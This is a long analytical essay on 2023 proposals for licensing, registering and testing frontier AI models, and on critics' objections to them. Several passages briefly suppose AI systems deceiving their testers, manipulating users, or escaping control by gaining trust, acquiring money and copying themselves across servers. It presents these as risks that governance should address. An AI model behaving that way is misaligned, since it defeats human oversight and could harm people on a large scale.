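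The question about control addresses the deployment safety problem. Testers would check whether the model refuses harmful requests, how easily users can trick it, and whether it can deceive the people testing it. They might also look inside the model for signs that it could manipulate people, such as a representation of a user's beliefs that affects what it tells that user.

A capability would count as dangerous only if it made serious harm significantly more likely than it would be without the model. Weapon-making instructions that anyone can easily find elsewhere would therefore count for little. The assessment should also account for society's defences, so the same model could become less risky over time as those defences improved.

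The next standard was scrutiny by outside experts, who might notice abilities that the company's staff had missed and would have less reason to play down bad results. Anderljung and colleagues wanted these experts to have enough time and money, and access to the model and any tools its users would have. The experts should report their findings to a regulator or the public, and should be able to check later updates to the model quickly. A hurried audit could be worse than none if it gave people false confidence.

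These standards leave a lot open, such as which tests a company must run and what result is good enough. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommended starting with broad legal principles, such as a duty to make systems safe and secure, and adding specific rules as knowledge improved. Detailed rules are easier to enforce, but they can go out of date or encourage box-ticking. The recommendation assumes that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. It also assumes that regulators will supervise companies closely, which is necessary because developers' interests differ from the public's. The authors acknowledged that anyone who rejected these assumptions might prefer more detailed rules from the start.

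### One model at four levels of risk

The assessment results would determine how a company could release its model. Anderljung and colleagues described four levels of risk and gave an example of each.

| Assessed risk | Example | What the developer would do |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers school-level biology questions | Release it with no extra restrictions under frontier AI rules |
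| No severe risk found, but significant uncertainty | An assistant that reads and combines scientific papers as well as a person, without new insights | Release it, watch it carefully and limit who can obtain the weights |
| Some severe risk, but also safe uses | An assistant that helps to create vaccines but could also predict pathogens that evade them | Release it only with strong safeguards, or only for beneficial uses |
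| Severe risk that safeguards cannot reliably reduce | An assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture | Keep it from the public, protect it from theft and consider deleting it |

Suppose a company has trained a research assistant that summarises biology papers as well as a scientist does. Its testers find no severe risk, but they do not know what the model might do with laboratory software that other companies are still developing, so the company classes the model as uncertain. It offers the model online, withholds the weights from high-risk parties, and watches for new techniques that could make the model more dangerous.

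The company would repeat a shorter version of the risk assessment every three months and before any large update, using the latest prompts, tools and fine-tuning methods. After 12 months without clear evidence of severe risk, it could reclassify the model as posing no severe risk and drop the extra restrictions. The paper gave both periods only as examples.

In month 15, testers connect the assistant to a new design program and find that it can help create vaccines, but also predict how a virus could evade them. The company reclassifies the model as posing severe risks but having some safe uses. It checks customers' identities, restricts fine-tuning and blocks certain applications. In month 18, the testers find that the model can design a dangerous virus and order the parts to make it, and that users can get around the safeguards. The company has to withdraw and secure the model, and any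 further experiments might need a regulator's approval.

This kind of monitoring addresses abilities that users discover or add after release, but it works only if the company still controls the weights. The company could have published the weights in month 12, when the extra restrictions ended, and the discoveries in months 15 and 18 would then have come too late for it to restrict access. A year without such discoveries is therefore weak evidence that open release is safe.

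Twelve months of monitoring may be too short. The best-known paper on step-by-step prompting appeared about 20 months after OpenAI announced GPT-3. The scheme also requires less evidence of safety after monitoring than at release. To be classed as posing no severe risk at release, a model has to be "incredibly unlikely" to pose one, even after substantial enhancements. After monitoring, it could pass if there is no clear evidence against it. A stricter version would keep an uncertain model's weights private until there was positive evidence that publishing them was safe.

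### Smaller steps and earlier forecasts

The stricter standards for frontier models included a limit on how far a developer could go beyond models already known to be safe. The limit could be a multiple of the training computation used for the largest of those models, adjusted for better algorithms. If that model used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the limit were ten times as much, the next model could use 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or about 7 × 10²⁵ if new methods had made training three times as efficient.

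Smaller steps leave less room for surprises and give researchers more models to compare, but they do not rule out sudden changes. GPT-3's large improvement at three-digit addition came between two versions that differed about thirteenfold in computation, so a tenfold limit could still allow a large jump in a particular skill. The limit also relies on computation as a measure of capability, so it would miss improvements like those behind o1.

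Developers would also have to forecast a planned model's abilities, as Shevlane and colleagues had proposed. If the forecast was worrying, they could test the model more often during training or wait until they had better security. This requirement addresses the unexpected-capabilities problem most directly, but forecasts can miss abilities that small models lack, so they are a better reason to take extra care than to skip later tests.

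Other standards included strong security to slow proliferation through theft, better training methods to make models easier to control, and an internal audit team to check whether the company was following its own rules.

### What developers have promised

After the 2024 international AI summit in Seoul, twelve companies published frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored these documents against 65 criteria adapted from AI research and from high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, and scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic.

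The scores measure written commitments, so a company may do more or less in practice. Stelling and colleagues acknowledged that the criteria are demanding for such a young field. But a company that matched the best commitment among the twelve on each criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. Most companies could therefore promise much more by adopting commitments that others have already made.

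The frameworks are especially weak on unexpected capabilities. Most companies scored close to zero for commitments to identify unknown risks. The frameworks concentrate on categories chosen in advance, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and do not describe how companies would detect other dangers. A company can therefore follow its framework and test its models thoroughly for known dangers while making little organised effort to find the kind of ability that most worried Anderljung and colleagues.

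Rules for deployment are also vague. All twelve companies scored below 25 percent for defining how much risk they would accept, and many of their limits depend on words such as "severe" with no way to measure them. Experts surveyed in 2023 largely agreed that companies should pause development if they detected dangerous capabilities, but most published frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as important as a pause, and leave unclear who would decide. Some companies have also weakened earlier commitments without clearly explaining why.

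Independent checks are rare even inside the companies. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks did more to help companies improve their own methods than to let outsiders hold them to account. If a company has promised only to consider a pause, a regulator cannot show that it broke its promise by continuing.

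## Other joint proposals of 2023

Between July and October 2023, researchers and campaigners published at least nine other proposals for governing the most capable AI models. At least seven mentioned that models can develop unexpected abilities. Most of the proposals, however, based their main demand on other concerns, such as how little governments knew, how easily models spread, or how bad it would be to lose control of a very capable system. The demands ranged from a confidential registry to a worldwide limit on training.

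### A registry for large models

Hadfield, Cuéllar and O’Reilly (2023) made the mildest proposal, in *It’s Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank that Cuéllar then led, published it on 12 July, six days after *Frontier AI Regulation*. Hadfield co-wrote both papers and had advised OpenAI on policy since 2018.

Hadfield and colleagues were mainly concerned that governments knew only what AI companies chose to tell them. Even the companies could only guess what their rivals were building. Hadfield's group thought it undemocratic to leave this knowledge, and the decisions that depend on it, entirely to executives with a legal duty to their shareholders.

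Hadfield and colleagues proposed requiring developers to register any model above a threshold of size and capability, set near or slightly above GPT-4. The developer would tell a government office, in confidence, how large the model was, how it had trained the model and on what data, and which capabilities it knew about. It would not have to hand over the model or the training data. In the United States, the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security could run the registry, perhaps under existing laws. The draft EU AI Act would have put details of foundation models in a public database and added other duties, whereas Hadfield and colleagues wanted to protect trade secrets and did not insist on further duties at that stage.

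Deploying or using an unregistered model would be illegal, so customers would have a reason to ask for proof of registration. The registry would have some of the force of a licence, because removing a model from it would make the model illegal to use. But Hadfield and colleagues mentioned this penalty only for inadequate or deceptive disclosures. A company could honestly register a model it knew to be dangerous and then release it, unless another law prohibited it.

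The article discussed unexpected capabilities when it considered what should follow registration. It said that disclosure and audits might be enough, or that governments might need new methods or full licensing, but that nobody could tell yet because it was unclear what the models could do. It used "emergent capabilities" to mean something broader than the jumps in test scores that Wei and colleagues had described, namely abilities that arise from complex interactions between a model and all the people and organisations using it. The dispute over test scores does not affect these abilities. But a developer cannot report them at registration, because they appear only once people use the model. A registry would need regular updates to record them, which the article did not discuss.

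Hadfield and colleagues also expected the registry to help separate honest developers from suspicious ones, since a company that evaded such a light requirement would deserve scrutiny. The government would still need another way to find companies that didn't register.

Hadfield later developed the idea in more detail with McKernon, Glasser and colleagues in *AI Model Registries* (October 2024). Under this version, developers would have to report a model before releasing it to the public and provide specific safety information as well as commercial details.

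### Holding back the weights

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, published in September, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) were mainly concerned about proliferation. They argued that some models likely to arrive soon would be too dangerous to release openly, at least at first. They defined highly capable foundation models as those that perform well across a broad range of mental tasks, often as well as a person or better.

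Seger and colleagues granted that openness has worked well for ordinary software, where both attackers and defenders can look for flaws in the code and defenders have gained more on balance. But they expected this balance to shift towards attackers as foundation models improved. Someone who has a model's weights can disable its safeguards, fine-tune it to add dangerous abilities, and study it for weaknesses that would be hard to find from outside. Defenders need a lot of time and money to investigate a flaw in a model, and often there is no simple fix. The developer cannot make people install a fix, and anyone who wants to exploit the flaw has a reason not to.

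The case against open release does not depend on capabilities being unexpected, because people can remove a published model's safeguards even if its developer understood the danger in advance. If developers could predict every capability, however, they could identify which models were safe to publish.

Unexpected capabilities make it harder to decide whether to release a model. Seger and colleagues noted that fine-tuning a released model or connecting it to other systems can change its behaviour in ways that nobody could have tested beforehand. They therefore wanted developers to assess how others might modify a model before making that decision.

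Seger and colleagues were unusually careful to consider what would be lost without open release, which lets outsiders evaluate models, speeds up useful research and spreads control over AI beyond a few companies. For each benefit, they looked for a safer way to get much of it. A company could give researchers and auditors special access, release a model in stages, or let the public take part in decisions about its development. They acknowledged that these alternatives had shortcomings.

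Seger and colleagues wanted governments to enforce safety measures when the stakes were high enough, and listed licensing, liability law and fines as ways to do so. They called for immediate work on the costs and legal feasibility of each. Their argument justifies a narrower rule than a licence for every release, because a rule about publishing weights would not have to restrict a company that only offers its model online. They also thought that existing models probably did not pose the most extreme risks, and that a model too dangerous to publish now might become safe to publish later, as society improved its defences.

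### Registration now, licences for later systems

*Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, October 2023) raised the problem of unexpected capabilities alongside a much larger fear. Its 24 authors included three winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, and the psychologist and Nobel laureate Daniel Kahneman.

They were most worried that people might permanently lose control of autonomous AI. Companies were racing to build systems that could match people at most mental work, and could soon afford training runs 100 to 1,000 times larger. The companies were also trying to make systems that pursue goals on their own, although nobody knew how to make those goals reliably match human values. A capable system with the wrong goals might gain people's trust, acquire money and copy itself across the world's servers. People might also hand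 over control voluntarily, because companies and armies that checked every AI decision would fall behind those that did not.

Bengio and colleagues cited unforeseen capabilities mainly to argue for testing and to decide which systems needed the most scrutiny. They wanted better evaluations because developers were discovering some capabilities only during training or well after release. They wanted regulators to focus on the few most powerful systems, which would have "the most hazardous and unpredictable capabilities", and to spare small, predictable models undue bureaucracy.

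"Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress" called for immediate measures, most of which would give regulators information. It proposed that regulators require companies to register models and report incidents, protect whistleblowers, and monitor the use of supercomputers. It also proposed giving regulators access to advanced systems before deployment, to test whether a system could copy itself, break into computers or make pandemic pathogens widely accessible.

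Licences were proposed for exceptionally capable future systems, such as models that could escape human control. Governments would have to "be prepared to license their development", to pause it if worrying capabilities appeared, and to require security that could withstand a hostile state's hackers. As in Altman's Senate testimony, licensing depended on how powerful the systems would be, not on whether their abilities were unexpected.

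Two of the paper's other demands are poorly suited to unexpected capabilities. Bengio and colleagues wanted developers to be legally accountable for harms that they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented. A company whose model caused harm through an unknown capability could argue that nobody had foreseen it, though the argument would be weaker if the company had skipped a test that would have revealed the capability. Bengio and colleagues also asked companies to publish "if-then" commitments, stating what they would do if they found a particular dangerous capability, but a company can write such a commitment only for a capability it has already thought of.

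*Science* published a revised version in May 2024 as *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. In 2023 Bengio and colleagues had asked for regulators to have access before deployment. In 2024 they wanted outside auditors to have on-site access from the start of development, including access to the model's inner workings and to fine-tuning. They also wanted developers to have to show that their plans kept risks acceptably low, partly because existing tests could easily miss problems. They called for rules that tighten automatically when AI reaches set levels of capability and relax if progress slows, and still said that governments should prepare for licensing. Of these demands, shifting the burden of proof to developers follows most directly from the problem of unexpected capabilities, because it determines what happens when tests are inconclusive.

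### Two responses to the White House

In May 2023 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public for advice on national priorities for AI. Researchers at two institutes with authors on *Frontier AI Regulation* responded in July, and both responses cited the paper as forthcoming.

*National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2023), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, gave unexpected capabilities more weight than any of the other proposals. It argued that larger models can develop dangerous abilities unintentionally and unpredictably, and recommended risk assessments to reduce the chance that a company would release a model with dangerous abilities it did not know about. Developers would also report training runs above a threshold. As a first step, the government could invite a few companies to voluntarily share information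 about their computation and test results, and a company could let officials use a model directly shortly before release.

Schuett and colleagues were unsure whether the next generation of models would justify licences, and thought the other requirements might be enough. They therefore asked for testing and reporting before licensing, even though their response relied the most on unexpected capabilities.

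In *Response to OSTP “National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Request for Information”*, Fist, Depp and Withers (2023) of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, put all three problems from *Frontier AI Regulation* into one sentence. Unlike that paper, their response said fairly clearly which problem led to which tool.

Fist and colleagues wanted to use a computation threshold to decide which developers needed a licence, because nobody could reliably tell what a planned model would be able to do. They wanted a federal regulator to license deployment because future systems could pose serious risks and would probably spread out of control if companies released them for download. Ideally, the regulator would license development too, because thieves or insiders could leak a model before its release and because "deployment" is hard to define. Fist also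 co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*, so this is direct evidence that at least one of that paper's co-authors justified licences by the severity and spread of the risks, and chose the threshold because capabilities were unpredictable.

Fist and colleagues suggested a threshold of about 10²⁷ bit operations, a unit from US export controls that weights each operation by the number of bits it uses. For the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training, that is roughly 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and they expected a training run of that size to cost about $100 million. They wanted the threshold to rise slowly as AI and safety methods improved, to avoid burdening smaller companies. "Frontier AI Regulation" had discussed lowering a threshold as algorithms became more efficient. Fist and colleagues also recognized the problem that more efficient algorithms posed for a threshold. They wanted regulators to assess individual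 models too, because any threshold based on computation would be imperfect.

They also proposed that federal agencies buy AI only from companies that followed safety practices such as risk assessments and strong cybersecurity. This would require no regulator, but it would not bind companies uninterested in government contracts.

### Checks on computing power and across borders

A registry or a licence works only if the government can tell who is training a large model. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that companies selling computing power check who their customers are, as banks must. Providers would keep records on customers whose use exceeded a threshold and report high-risk ones to the US government. The threshold would change over time to keep covering high-risk development without burdening other customers.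 Both responses to the White House also called for such checks, and Fist and colleagues estimated that the checks would affect far less than 1 percent of cloud users.

Egan and Heim aimed to control frontier development and unwanted proliferation. Their scheme regulates access to computing power, so it doesn't require a forecast of what a model will be able to do. For the same reason, it gives the government no information about a model's abilities. It also does little about a developer that owns its data centres, or about someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model with less computation than the threshold. Egan and Heim presented it as a complement to other rules, and wanted other countries to adopt similar schemes so that customers could not avoid the rules by going abroad.

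*International Governance of Civilian AI*, published in August 2023 by Robert Trager and 11 co-authors, proposed an international organisation that would certify countries, rather than companies or models, if their domestic oversight met agreed standards. Member countries could refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries and stop exporting specialised chips to those countries. Aviation has a similar system, in which an international body reviews how well each country oversees its airlines, and other governments can restrict flights from countries with poor oversight.

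The main problem here was that a dangerous model built under one country's weak rules could harm people everywhere. Trade restrictions would give companies and governments a reason to accept the standards. *Frontier AI Regulation* had tried to create that incentive by regulating the models that people in a country could use. Certification, however, cannot make up for weak standards, because if the agreed tests miss a dangerous ability, every certified country could miss it too.

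### A stop button and a limit on training

The Center for AI Policy, a new advocacy group in Washington, wanted the government to be able to stop dangerous projects. Its director, Larsen (2023), called this a "stop button for AI" in *Introducing the Center for AI Policy*. The group's draft law would have created a federal authority to monitor hardware, license advanced systems and shut down frontier development in a clear emergency. In a comment to a federal advisory committee that October, Larsen based the case on the possibility that AI might become more capable than people and threaten national security within three to ten years. Companies would need a licence before developing or deploying a frontier model.

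The draft defined frontier AI broadly. A model could qualify by scoring 70 percent on the MMLU exam or by training on a trillion tokens, and the draft also set thresholds for size and training cost. Meta's Llama 2, the best openly available model at the time, scored 68.9 percent on the MMLU. Readers of an online forum objected that the definition covered many harmless models, since nearly all of Meta's Llama models had trained on at least a trillion tokens. Larsen dropped the token threshold but defended a wide definition in comments he described as his personal opinions.

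Larsen argued that the definition determined which models the authority could examine, not which ones it would restrict. He said the definition would inevitably include some harmless models because of "the difficulty with predicting the exact capabilities of a model before training". He promised a quick exemption for clearly safe models and planned to replace the single definition with tiers, the lower of which would require only reporting.

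This is the most direct use of unexpected capabilities to justify the scope of a law. It supports leaving a margin for error but not any particular width, so it could also justify a limit of 50 percent. A developer also could not be certain from the MMLU limit whether it needed a licence to train, because a planned model has no score yet. The Center for AI Policy later narrowed its proposal. Its model legislation for 2025 exempted developers that spent less than $1 billion on training.

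Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *Taking control*, proposed the strictest rules. Writing for the campaign group Control AI just before an international summit on AI safety in Britain, they argued that building ever larger and more autonomous systems could lead to human extinction. They wanted governments to ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, except at a single international research institution. This limit was a hundredth of the example threshold in *Frontier AI Regulation*, and Google's PaLM had already exceeded it in 2022.

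For models below this limit but above a lower "danger threshold", companies would need permission to train and have to give positive evidence that the model was safe. They might show, for example, that it could not deceive people on its own, or that getting around its safeguards would cost more than $100,000. Miotti and Wasil acknowledged that experts did not know how to provide such evidence, so until somebody worked that out, this rule could also amount to a ban.

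Miotti and Wasil used unexpected capabilities to argue against relying on tests. The voluntary policies that companies such as Anthropic had begun to adopt let a company keep building larger models until tests showed that one was dangerous. Miotti and Wasil objected that this would require a complete list of dangerous capabilities and reliable tests for all of them. Neither existed, and people regularly discovered abilities long after a model had reached millions of users. Shevlane and colleagues had accepted much the same limitations but recommended more thorough testing. They disagreed with Miotti and Wasil over what a company may do when its tests find no dangerous capabilities. An inconclusive test is a much weaker reason to go ahead if the worst outcome is extinction than if the company can withdraw the model and repair the damage.

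Miotti and Wasil also proposed that governments prepare for dangerous capabilities discovered after a model's release by holding regular drills. In one example, officials would imagine that a new prompting technique had made ChatGPT useful for dangerous cyberattacks, then contact OpenAI and have it withdraw ChatGPT for a few minutes. The drill would test whether the government could act quickly enough.

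### How independent the proposals were

Six of the nine proposals shared at least one author with *Frontier AI Regulation*, so their agreement that models can have unexpected abilities and that governments need to know more about them may be less broad than it looks. Hadfield co-wrote both the registry proposal and the paper by Bengio and colleagues. Anderljung, Jonas Schuett and Anton Korinek contributed to the paper on open release, and Anderljung and Schuett also contributed to the response from the Centre for the Governance of AI. Fist wrote for CNAS, where Anderljung was an adjunct fellow, and Trager and Lewis Ho worked on international certification. Lennart Heim, who wrote about identity checks with Egan, also contributed to the certification paper and the Centre's response, which connects a seventh proposal to the group.

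The institutions overlapped as well. The paper on open release had 22 authors, 12 of whom were affiliated with the Centre for the Governance of AI. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* describes workshops that CSET and CNAS held that summer on how to define and regulate frontier AI. The participants included sceptics, and staff from Microsoft and OpenAI served as technical contributors.

The paper by Bengio and colleagues is stronger evidence of wider support, because only one of its 24 authors had worked on *Frontier AI Regulation*, although Bengio had co-written *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. But as evidence of unforeseen abilities, it cited the same research by Wei and colleagues as both responses to the White House did. Several groups accepted that evidence without testing it independently.

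People who had worked together on the July paper made different demands. Fist wanted Congress to create a licensing regulator, Anderljung and Schuett were unsure whether licences were needed yet, and Hadfield wanted to begin with a registry. Larsen at the Center for AI Policy, and Miotti and Wasil, proposed the strictest controls on training. None of these three had worked on the July paper, and they differed from the others mainly in how soon they expected a catastrophe and how far they would trust a test that found nothing.

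| Proposal | Leading problem | Main tool | Trigger | Point of intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and colleagues | Governments know too little | Confidential national registry | Size and capability near or slightly above GPT-4 | Before deployment or use |
| Seger and colleagues | Proliferation through open release | Risk assessment and limits on publishing weights | Assessed risk of a highly capable model | Before open release |
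| Bengio and colleagues | Loss of control over autonomous AI | Registration and testing, with licences in reserve | The most powerful systems; exceptional capability for licences | Development and before deployment |
| Schuett and colleagues | Unexpected dangerous capabilities | Risk assessments and reports on training | Possible dangerous capabilities; large training runs | Training, release and afterwards |
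| Fist and colleagues | Proliferation and severe harm | Licences and checks on data centres | About 10²⁷ bit operations | Before training and deployment |
| Egan and Heim | Uncontrolled development and proliferation | Identity checks by computing providers | A changing threshold for computing power | When a customer obtains computing power |
| Trager and colleagues | Weak oversight in some countries | International certification and trade restrictions | Whether a country meets agreed standards | National oversight and trade |
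| Larsen | Catastrophe from very capable AI | Licences and emergency shutdown | Test score, size or training cost | Before training and deployment, and in an emergency |
| Miotti and Wasil | Extinction | International limit on training | 10²⁴ FLOP, with a lower threshold for proof of safety | Before training |

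## Objections to licensing, and the replies

The argument for licences rests on three claims: a general-purpose model may have a dangerous ability that nobody has found, the government therefore has to act on the model itself before people use it, and a licence can do this without imposing an unacceptable burden. Critics attacked all three between June 2023 and February 2024. Refuting the first claim would remove the reason for any special rules, but the case for testing models can survive an objection to the third.

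### How much danger a language model adds

Guha and colleagues questioned the unexpected-capabilities problem, using biological weapons as their example. They compared the alarm about AI in 2023 with an episode in 2010, when a technology executive announced "the first life form out of a computer". Congress held a hearing on synthetic biology, which includes building organisms from manufactured DNA, and people worried that amateurs working at home would create new pathogens. One article described a scenario in which terrorists designed a virus to target the president's DNA. The predicted disasters did not happen, and a later study by the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, found that most hobbyists were still learning the basics and that their open culture made it very unlikely that people with bad intentions could infiltrate the movement.

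The alarm in 2023 came partly from a class at MIT, where students without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots suggested four viruses, explained how to make them from synthetic DNA, and named suppliers that were unlikely to screen orders. Guha and colleagues found the same four viruses on Wikipedia, along with similar guidance on some of the other steps. They concluded that nobody knew how much risk language models added to what people could already look up. If the models added very little, licensing them would leave the danger in place, and governments would do better to inspect the laboratories and suppliers that can make the material.

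One false alarm is weak evidence about the next technology, and Guha and colleagues themselves wrote that the hobbyists had proved harmless "at least for the moment". Their Wikipedia comparison is also incomplete. The MIT researchers reported that the chatbots identified detailed laboratory protocols and explained how to troubleshoot them, but the comparison includes nothing similar from Wikipedia. Beginners need that kind of help most. But the class did not show that a student could get further with a chatbot than with a search engine, so the added risk was indeed unclear.

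Anderljung and Korinek restated the case for regulation in January 2024. They thought the next generation of models might have dangerous capabilities, and that the chance was high enough to justify rules, but they did not claim that the danger already existed. They also supported standards for screening DNA orders, so they agreed with Guha and colleagues about suppliers. The two groups disagreed about whether to regulate models before anyone had measured the added risk. The evidence from Wikipedia is a good argument against licensing the models of 2023, but the July paper did not propose that. It is a weaker reply to the unexpected-capabilities problem, because it concerns a danger that people had already thought of.

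### Controlling uses instead of models

Four days after *Frontier AI Regulation* came out, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, published a long reply, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), which had started as a search for the paper's weak points. Howard compared a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, since nobody can make either impossible to misuse. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also compared a model to a computer in a later essay, which the Berkman Klein Center (2024) summarised as arguing that safety "is not a model property".

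Howard concluded that the law should regulate what people do with models and hold them liable for any harm they cause. Anyone who connected AI to sensitive infrastructure, such as a chemical laboratory, would have to disclose it, and some connections would need safety checks in advance. If criminals could use a benchtop DNA printer to make a pathogen, governments should secure the printers, which would be a big job but easier than controlling the world's computers.

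This objection is that even if models may be dangerous, it does not follow that the government must regulate the models themselves. Anderljung and colleagues had argued that regulation may fail to prevent severe risks if it does not require enough testing before deployment. Howard called this a "non-sequitur" on the grounds that a model only calculates numbers, so developing one harms nobody until someone uses it. But the sentence he quoted was about testing before deployment, so his point about development does not answer it. He also thought that thieves had effective ways to get a model and that copying a stolen one was trivially easy. If so, a company that trains a dangerous model creates something that others can steal and use, and a law that applies only once a model is used would come too late to make the company protect it.

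Anderljung and Korinek agreed that governments should intervene as close to the harm as possible, and pointed out that many harmful uses of AI were already illegal. But they argued that some protections depend on controlling when people get access. For example, if a model can find unknown flaws in software, the software's makers should be able to use it to fix them before hackers get access, and a law against hacking cannot guarantee that order. They compared this to aviation, where the government approves each new type of aircraft and also has rules for pilots, maintenance and passengers.

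Howard's objection is strongest on open release. Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers to withhold the weights of potentially dangerous models until they could show that deployment was safe. Howard replied that nobody could show this for an open model, because anyone could fine-tune it for a new purpose. A temporary delay could therefore become a permanent ban on releasing frontier models openly. Anderljung and Korinek did not really answer this point, and called only for "great restraint" in such releases.

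The dispute about where to intervene has continued. In a Hoover Institution paper, *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026) considers it broadly feasible for a country to regulate how people apply AI, but much harder to regulate the development of the most capable systems worldwide.

### Rules that catch the wrong models

Even if some models are dangerous enough to regulate, the rules may cover the wrong ones. Guha and colleagues made this argument against registration, and thought it applied even more strongly to licensing. Researchers had no agreed way to measure catastrophic risk, so officials could not consistently apply a criterion based on dangerous capabilities. Criteria based on computation would miss small models that had become as capable as large ones, a weakness that Hooker later examined in more detail.

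Even if a regulator correctly finds that a model falls below the licensing threshold, a new prompting technique or a connection to other software could take it over the threshold after deployment. Companies could also design their models to avoid meeting the criteria. When the United States banned exports of powerful chips to China, Nvidia designed a slower chip that stayed under the limit. An AI developer could likewise adjust a model so that a regulator's test misses the ability it was meant to detect. Broad criteria would cover too many models, since Hugging Face alone hosted more than 120,000 in 2023.

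This objection relies on much the same evidence as the case for regulation, including the late discovery of step-by-step prompting. It therefore supports the claim that the unexpected-capabilities problem is real, but casts doubt on the proposed solution.

A registry can avoid part of the difficulty if registration does not imply that a model is safe. Developers could register every model trained with more than a set amount of computation and update the entry when they learn something new about the model. Guha and colleagues noted that existing registration schemes often require such updates. If a model were later enhanced, the developer would revise its entry, and the change would not mean that the regulator had made a mistake.

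A licence involves a judgement about safety, so regulators would have to decide which changes require a new application. The FDA, which had approved more than 500 medical devices that use AI by October 2022, has begun to let manufacturers describe planned updates so that the original approval covers them. But this works only for changes that the manufacturer foresees, and would not cover a new prompt invented by a user or a tool built by another company.

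### Whether anyone could enforce a licence

Kapoor and Narayanan responded to the first calls for licensing in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published on 10 June 2023, before *Frontier AI Regulation*. They argued that licensing would not work because people with bad intentions would not apply for a licence, so governments would have to monitor the data centres where developers train models. As training became cheaper, governments would have to monitor more and more computing, which would require unprecedented cooperation between countries.

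Kapoor and Narayanan gave the example of Falcon, one of the most capable open language models of the time, whose developers trained it on 384 specialised chips for 60 days. At the rental prices quoted in the article, between $1.44 and $4.10 per chip per hour, the training would cost $0.8 million to $2.3 million. They estimated that it cost less than $1 million, since large customers usually pay lower prices. Howard added that volunteers could train models together over the internet, using the graphics chips in their gaming computers. A government could prevent this only by monitoring personal computers, which he considered unacceptable.

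Tom Wheeler, who chaired the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, compared unlicensed AI to pirate radio in *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (Brookings, 2024). During his tenure, the FCC shut down a station in a Brooklyn attic that consisted of only a laptop and an ordinary transmitter. Wheeler expected "pirate AI" to be similarly possible because people can download open models for free and modify them. It might be even harder to stop, since running a model on a computer doesn't reveal its location the way broadcasting does.

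These examples are more convincing for older models than for the newest ones. Falcon was much cheaper than GPT-4, which Howard thought might have cost about $100 million, but he acknowledged that the best open models were not as good as GPT-4. Companies with large budgets had trained all the leading models. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) noted that training a frontier model takes so much computing power that the companies providing that power may be able to detect the training. Carpenter and Ezell were more worried about developers in countries with weaker rules.

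Kapoor and Narayanan thought licensing would "at most, buy a few years of time". They reported that the cost of training an image-recognition system to a given standard had fallen by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, or by half about every 15 months. At that rate, a $100 million training run would cost $10 million after a little over four years and $1 million after eight and a half, though the cost of language models could fall faster.

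Anderljung had told 80,000 Hours much the same thing, but saw the delay as a benefit because it would give society time to prepare. The two sides therefore disagreed more about the value of the delay than about how long a licence would work. How much a few years helped would depend on whether companies and governments used them to fix software or screen DNA orders.

Kapoor and Narayanan argued that nobody could enforce licensing and that it would stifle competition. A commentator on an online forum saw a tension between these claims, because a rule that people could easily ignore should not hold back many competitors. But both claims can be true, as the commentator partly conceded. Law-abiding small companies might give up while criminals carried on, so the rule would reduce competition without removing the danger.

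Other critics thought the paper's tools were too weak. Another forum writer objected that fines and public criticism come after a company has broken the rules, by which time a single violation might have caused a catastrophe. One co-author replied that no law achieves perfect compliance, and that the group had looked for measures its members could agree on. Anderljung answered that he expected something like licensing to be necessary, and that papers with many authors often make weaker recommendations than some of their authors would like.

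### Who gains from a licence

The most common objection was that licences would make a few companies too powerful. Howard took this argument furthest by considering two possible futures. If AI stops improving before it becomes extremely powerful, licences are unnecessary but do tolerable harm. If it becomes the most powerful technology in history, licences leave it in the hands of a few companies while everyone else uses a restricted service. People inside those companies could fine-tune the full models, study how they work and use them to build better ones. Outsiders would try to steal the models, spend $100 million building their own, or get themselves appointed to the body that grants the licences.

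Kapoor and Narayanan described more ordinary harms. If thousands of applications use the same model, a security flaw in that model affects all of them. A job applicant might be rejected by every employer because all of them use the same screening tool. A few developers would have great influence over what people can say and what they believe, and could dismiss critics as uninformed outsiders when governments made new rules.

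Wheeler drew on experience with the FCC, which oversees more than three million licences to use the radio spectrum. The FCC originally expected broadcasters to provide competition, fairness and a diversity of voices in return for their licences. According to Wheeler, the industry persuaded the government to weaken or drop these conditions, and the licences came to protect the businesses that held them.

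The comparison with radio licensing is weaker in one respect. Radio licences exclude competitors partly because stations on the same frequency in the same place interfere with one another. AI models do not interfere in this way, and Wheeler acknowledged that algorithms are not scarce as airwaves are, so a regulator could license every developer that met the standard. The main barrier would then be the cost of meeting it, although the companies could still lobby to change the conditions.

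The burden of that cost depends on which models the rules cover. If the required tests cost $5 million, they would add 5 percent to the cost of a $100 million training run but 500 percent to the cost of a $1 million one. So if regulators lowered a compute threshold to keep up with better algorithms, they would increase the burden on small developers. Anderljung and Korinek expected the rules to apply only to a handful of rich companies. They accepted that the market might still become more concentrated, and proposed subsidizing smaller developers and using antitrust law against companies that abused their position.

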